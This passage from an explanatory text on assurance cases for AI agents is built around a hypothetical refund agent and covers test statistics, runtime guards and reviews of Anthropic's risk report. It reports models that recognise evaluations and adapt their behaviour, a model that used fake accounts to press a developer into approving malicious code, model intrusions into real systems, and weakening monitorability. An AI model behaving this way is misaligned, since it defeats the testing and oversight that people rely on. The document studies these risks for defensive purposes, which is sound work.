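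Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers replied that some organisations run dangerous, complicated operations for years with very few serious accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others. Crews trained constantly, reported small mistakes and let the person who knew most about a problem make the decision. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor could stop a landing. On this view, accidents depend on how people organise the work as well as on the technology.

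The disagreement is hard to settle because Perrow predicted accidents but did not say when they would happen, so a good safety record does not refute him. Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons, and concluded that Perrow's view explained more of the evidence. Aircraft carriers may also be less tightly coupled than they look, since a crew can often delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere.

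Agent systems can have both of Perrow's properties. Any text a model reads may affect what it does next, and the refund agent can send money within seconds. The practices that protect a carrier's crew also depend on people noticing a problem in time to act, but nobody at Anthropic noticed the police tip for 72 days.

The shop can create that time by holding every refund above €500 for a day, telling the customer the name on the receiving account, and letting any member of staff cancel the payment. The delay would make honest customers wait a day longer, and it would give the flatmate another day to change the account after the staff member has approved the refund. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend repeating the hazard analysis after each new protection for this reason. Repeating it here would show that the delay is safe only if the approval is tied to one account.

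## What test results can support in an assurance case

Suppose the shop fixes every problem found in its hazard analysis, then runs the refund agent on 3,000 test requests without a wrong payment. The decision to release the agent depends on how low a failure rate those runs can establish and on what other evidence the shop has.

### The rule of three

If an agent fails on a share p of requests, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. If n trials produce no failures, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

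| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 8 years |

One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the shop would need about 4,700 runs to support the claim that 3,000 clean runs support. If the shop repairs the fault, it has to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

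The trials have to resemble real requests and be independent of each other. Suppose 1% of real messages make the agent fail every time and the rest never do. If a tester picks 100 past messages and runs each one 30 times, there is a 37% chance that none of the failing messages are included. All 3,000 runs would then succeed, and treating them as independent would put the failure rate below about 0.1%, when it is really 1%. A tester needs many different messages to find the rare ones that cause failures.

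The rule also holds only if the tester notices every failure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a monitor to detect models that cheat in its tests, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If the shop's test script catches only 80% of wrong payments, the upper bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

Searches of past records have the same weakness. After its first search missed one of the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. The four may also be unusually alike, since they all happened in tests built by the same outside company.

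### Failure rates too low to test for

Butler and Finelli considered three ways to show that software almost never fails, and argued that none of them works for life-critical systems. The first is to run the software and wait for failures, which takes too long, as the earlier figures for airliners show. The second is to fit a curve to the times between failures as programmers remove faults, but the curve must extend far beyond the data. The third is to use redundant versions, but showing that they fail independently is just as hard.

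Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose someone starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats all values as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this gives the even odds mentioned earlier. To be 99% sure that the next 1,000 hours will be free of failures, an engineer with no other information would need to have seen 99,000 failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini thought that other evidence, such as good development practice, could add some confidence but could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

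Aircraft engineers narrow that gap with detailed knowledge of how a system works. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the engineers don't need lifetime confidence on the first day. Only a few aircraft of a new type fly in the first year, so confidence in perhaps 100,000 hours is enough to begin. With strong prior evidence, that might take 10,000 hours of testing. The first year's record then helps justify operation in the second, a process they call bootstrapping.

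The shop lacks the same prior evidence, but it could also start small, letting the agent handle 100 requests a day and raising the number as the clean record grows. If it counts requests instead of hours, 3,000 clean runs give it about a 91% chance of getting through the next 300 without a wrong payment.

Where the stakes are modest, as they are for the shop, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that representative testing might provide adequate assurance, particularly with runtime checks.

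### Forecasting rare failures from a smaller sample

The rule of three counts only failures and successes, so it discards information about near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses some of that information to predict how a model will behave over many more requests than were tested.

They measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. For a specific piece of text, a tester can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to successive words, without waiting for the text to appear. The method then works as follows:

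1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
2. Take the highest scores in the sample and plot the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed each one.
3. Fit a straight line, a shape suggested by extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected after release.

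Suppose the worst of 1,000 messages has a one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of causing a wrong payment, and the worst of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has halved. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in messages, the worst of 100,000 will cause a wrong payment one time in 100, and the worst of a million will cause one one time in ten. Running each of the 10,000 messages once would probably show no failures.

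Jones and colleagues reported successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had sampled. The forecasts assume that later requests come from the same population as the sample and that the line stays straight. A phrase that occurs in one message in a million and always causes a failure could break the second assumption without appearing in a small sample.

The method is also harder to use on an agent. A wrong payment can result from a long series of tool calls, so the tester may have to run each message thousands of times to estimate its probability. An alarming forecast would be a good reason to delay the release, but a reassuring one would be weaker evidence because it depends on the rare messages resembling the common ones.

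### Changes after the test

Neither method covers an attacker, who chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random and can adapt them to the defence. Even with honest customers, the shop may be running a different agent a month after testing.

Suppose the shop handles 30,000 requests a month and its supplier updates the model every month. A month without failures puts an upper bound of one in 10,000 on that version's failure rate, but then the shop replaces the version. The shop could never use operating experience to support a claimed failure rate of one in a million unless it had good reason to think that each update left the rare failures unchanged. It can ask the supplier for a version that stays the same, but the policies, the tools and the customers' habits will still change.

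### Models that recognise tests

A model can also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. AISI examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as its developers intend.

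Suppose the refund agent were equally suspicious and always behaved well when it suspected a test. Of 10,000 clean runs, only 400 would be evidence of how it behaves with real customers. The bound on its failure rate there would be 3/400, or 0.75%, instead of 0.03%. Even the 400 might be a poor sample, because the agent could suspect a test without writing that it did.

That is the worst case. A model may consider the possibility that it is being evaluated without believing it, and a suspicious model may still behave as it normally would. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being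 evaluated.

OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, as AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports. Unrealistic data and inconsistent tool replies can reveal a test. Obvious clues include a customer called "Test User 7" and a payment tool with "sandbox" in its name.

The shop could replay real requests, with personal details replaced by plausible ones, through tools that look exactly like the live ones. Half the requests would include an obvious clue that the agent is being tested. If the agent makes more mistakes without the clue, its ordinary test scores are too high. If it makes no mistakes in either half, the comparison is inconclusive, because the failures may be too rare to show up.

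Testers learn that a model suspects it is being tested mainly from its written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If written reasoning becomes less informative, fewer remarks about being tested may not mean that fewer models suspect a test.

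### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

An assurance case shows what a clean test is supposed to prove and what else has to be true for the proof to hold. It has four main parts, illustrated here with the limit on refunds:

- The claim is that the shop never refunds more than the customer paid for an order.
- The evidence includes a review of the payment tool's code and tests with amounts just below, at and above the original charge.
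- The argument is that every refund goes through the payment tool, and that the tool rejects any amount above the charge in its own records.
- A doubt is that the tool might check each refund separately, in which case two refunds of €40 on a €60 order would both pass.

Specialists call such a doubt a defeater. To answer it, the shop could make the tool add up all refunds on an order, then test that change. If the shop could not answer the doubt, it would have to weaken the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to be indefeasible, meaning no further information is likely to overturn its conclusion. They recommend having people argue against the case before anyone relies on it.

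They also separate three questions about the software. For the payment tool, an engineer would ask whether the specified check is enough to prevent overpayment, whether the code implements it correctly, and whether any other code in the tool could cause harm. Boundary tests mainly address the second question. The case of the two €40 refunds concerns the first, because code that checks each refund separately could match its specification and still allow the overpayment.

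The assurance case has to cover the whole system in its actual setting. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation authority certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but approves software only as part of a particular aircraft. Similarly, a model's score for resisting prompt injection can be evidence in the shop's case but cannot replace it, because the score was measured with different tools, different instructions and probably different attackers.

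### Trusting a guard instead of the model

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to justify relying on an AI system. The trustworthiness perspective uses careful training and testing to try to establish that the model itself behaves well. The dependability perspective, which they prefer, relies on a runtime guard. This is a simpler, separately checked component that can block or replace the model's actions. Real systems usually combine the two perspectives.

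An uncrewed aircraft that is safe anywhere within a certain block of airspace is a good candidate for a guard. The AI can fly it in any way, while a conventional navigation system checks its position and takes over if the aircraft is about to leave the block. The engineers then need strong evidence about the navigation system but very little about the AI.

The shop's refund limits work the same way. An excessive payment occurs only if the planner requests one and a fault in the payment tool lets it through. If one in 1,000 of the planner's requests is excessive, and engineers are 99.9% sure that the tool's check has no fault, the probability of an excessive payment on any given request is at most about one in a million.

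This multiplication is safer than multiplying the error rates of two models. Two models may both fail on the same hard request, but a check without faults does not fail on any request. However, the result is a degree of confidence, not a frequency, so excessive payments might get through every day if the check does contain a fault.

A guard also needs a safe action to take when it finds a problem. The shop can hold a refund for a day with little harm, but an aircraft in flight or a car on a motorway cannot always stop safely.

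Nuclear power stations have a limitation system between the ordinary controls and the emergency shutdown system. It corrects the plant before conditions become dangerous, so the shutdown system seldom has to act. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system, but the limitation system prevents expensive interruptions. The shop's checker can play a similar role. If it removes most bad plans, fewer refunds will hit the fixed limits and wait for staff, even though the assurance case does not depend on the checker to enforce those limits.

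### Guards that have to judge

Ordinary code can easily compare two amounts, but detecting some dangers requires a component that can interpret the world. For example, a guard for a self-driving car may need the locations of pedestrians. If it gets those locations from the car's own AI, it will miss any pedestrian that the AI missed.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Arizona as an example. The car's sensors detected a woman walking a bicycle more than five seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle, and never worked out her path. Even a perfectly programmed guard would have had no better information if it relied on that software's output.

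The refund agent faces this problem when it decides whether a photograph shows a broken kettle. A second image model might catch some false claims, but the shop would need evidence about that model too, and a fraudster could search for a photograph that both models misclassify.

One solution is to change the task so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track, where it does not need to recognise other traffic. The shop could pay only after the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel and an employee has looked inside. Customers would wait longer, but the payment tool could check a return record instead of assessing a photograph.

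Another solution is to use different guards in different circumstances. A car might rely on radar and emergency braking in traffic, and on cameras and speed control on a motorway. The shop could check a courier's record when a parcel is lost and require a return when goods are damaged. The system then has to choose which guard to use, and that choice should not depend only on what the customer says, because a fraudster would pick the category with the weakest check.

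Guards that rely on judgment also raise false alarms. Suppose 10 of 1,000 daily requests are fraudulent, and an AI guard catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the honest ones. Staff would receive about 59 alarms a day, about 50 of them false. They might soon start approving every flagged request, which would remove the protection.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends basing the amount of monitoring on the stakes of an action, whether it can be reversed, and how much freedom the agent has. Its examples of irreversible actions are financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages. The refund agent makes financial transactions and sends messages, so the checks on both need to run before the action, because an alarm afterwards could only limit further damage.

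### A case for the refund agent

The shop could start with a narrow case that covers only refunds of up to €500 to the card used for the purchase. Staff would still handle refunds to bank accounts, which led to several of the hazards in the earlier analysis. The payment tool would pay out no more than €3,000 a day automatically.

The case's two main claims are that wrong payments will cost the shop at most €9,000 before staff stop them, and that fewer than one in 1,000 honest requests will end in a wrong refund.

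| Supporting claim | Tests and other evidence | Doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool keeps to its limits whatever the planner does | Code review, boundary tests, and runs in which a program that sends arbitrary requests replaces the planner | Can the agent reach the money through another tool? |
| An interrupted refund is never paid twice | Fault injection that loses or delays the confirmation | What if the planner words the second request differently? |
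| Fewer than one honest request in 1,000 ends in a wrong refund | At least 3,000 clean runs from request to payment, each with a different recent message | Has the model changed, or did it recognise the test? |
| The checker catches most of the planner's bad plans | Counts of joint failures, and errors planted partway through a run | Does one attack deceive both? |
| The shop has identified the main hazards | Hazard analysis, tests of every pair of conditions, and tests with several protections switched off | Has anything happened in operation that was not on the list? |
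| Staff stop a series of wrong payments within three days | Unannounced drills with planted wrong payments | Would they notice many small payments as well as one large one? |

The €9,000 is three days at the daily limit. That figure depends on the payment tool and the staff, and hardly at all on the language models, so the shop can keep the claim based on it when a supplier updates a model. The claim about honest customers does depend on the models, so the shop has to retest it after each update.

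The possible loss depends as much on how quickly staff notice a failure as on the daily limit. If they took 72 days to notice, as Anthropic did with the false police tip, the loss could reach €216,000.

Adversarial tests have a different role from the others. A single successful attack on the payment limits would refute the first supporting claim, while a failed attack adds some confidence that the limits hold but cannot establish it.

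Doubts about the supporting claims also add up. If each of the six has a 5% chance of being false, there could be a 30% chance that at least one is. The shop should therefore spend most effort on the claims that protect it from the largest losses. The case does not cover customers' personal data, for which the shop would need a separate case.

### Keeping the case up to date

Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, set out research priorities based on contributions from more than 100 people in 13 countries. A companion report on AI agents covers ten principles for managing their risks. Its recommendations for testing go well beyond a test before release:

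- Set conditions for releasing, updating and withdrawing an agent, according to its autonomy and the sensitivity of its work, and reassess it while it operates.
- Have outside evaluators test the agent in realistic environments that change as it acts.
- Attack the complete agent, as well as the model, and continue to do so as its abilities change.
- Simulate compromised tools, for example by intercepting the agent's calls to outside services.
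- Test agents together, even if each has passed its tests alone.
- Watch for changes in behaviour with a monitor that is independent of the agent and does not rely on the agent's own reports.

These recommendations fit the refund agent well, but they don't specify how many clean trials are needed or what failure rate is acceptable. According to the companion report, testing and deployment have fewer established technical practices than other stages of an agent's life. The shop would have to set its own numbers, based on what it can afford to lose.

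The companion report also describes an Amazon Web Services approach in which a system automatically reduces an agent's autonomy after a security event. In the shop, ordinary code could set the daily limit to zero whenever refunds don't match the card company's records.

Observation after release can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Claude Mythos Preview. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic acknowledged that long tasks on a network were hard to test in so short a time. The institute argues that control should therefore depend mainly on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

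Guards also need testing while they are in service. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post, says that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for chemical and biological misuse, and revised an earlier risk rating. The shop could send a harmless but forbidden request through its live payment tool every day and raise an alarm if the tool accepts it.

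### Outside review of a real case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured much like an assurance case. In one part, Anthropic argues that misalignment (goals or behaviour that the developer did not intend) posed a low risk of catastrophic harm in the models it had as of July. Eight claims support this conclusion, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

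Four kinds of evidence support the claim about unnoticed misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately designed training to go wrong, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. The listed limitations include the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. This possibility weakens the behavioural tests most directly, but it could also weaken the evidence from earlier models if they recognised their tests too.

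Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version of the report.

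The review therefore accepts the main conclusion but rejects much of the support for it. This matters for the next model because evidence that a model behaves well might at least partly carry over to a more capable successor, while an argument from limited capability gets weaker with every improvement. Similarly, the shop could argue that its agent is safe because it handles only ten refunds a day, which may be true but wouldn't justify letting it handle a thousand.

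Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check the underlying evidence. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It covered the risk that AI systems speed up AI research. Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

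Reviews of this kind are harder than checking a payment tool. The shop can compare its refunds with the card company's statement, but the reviewers and the company have no agreed test to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.
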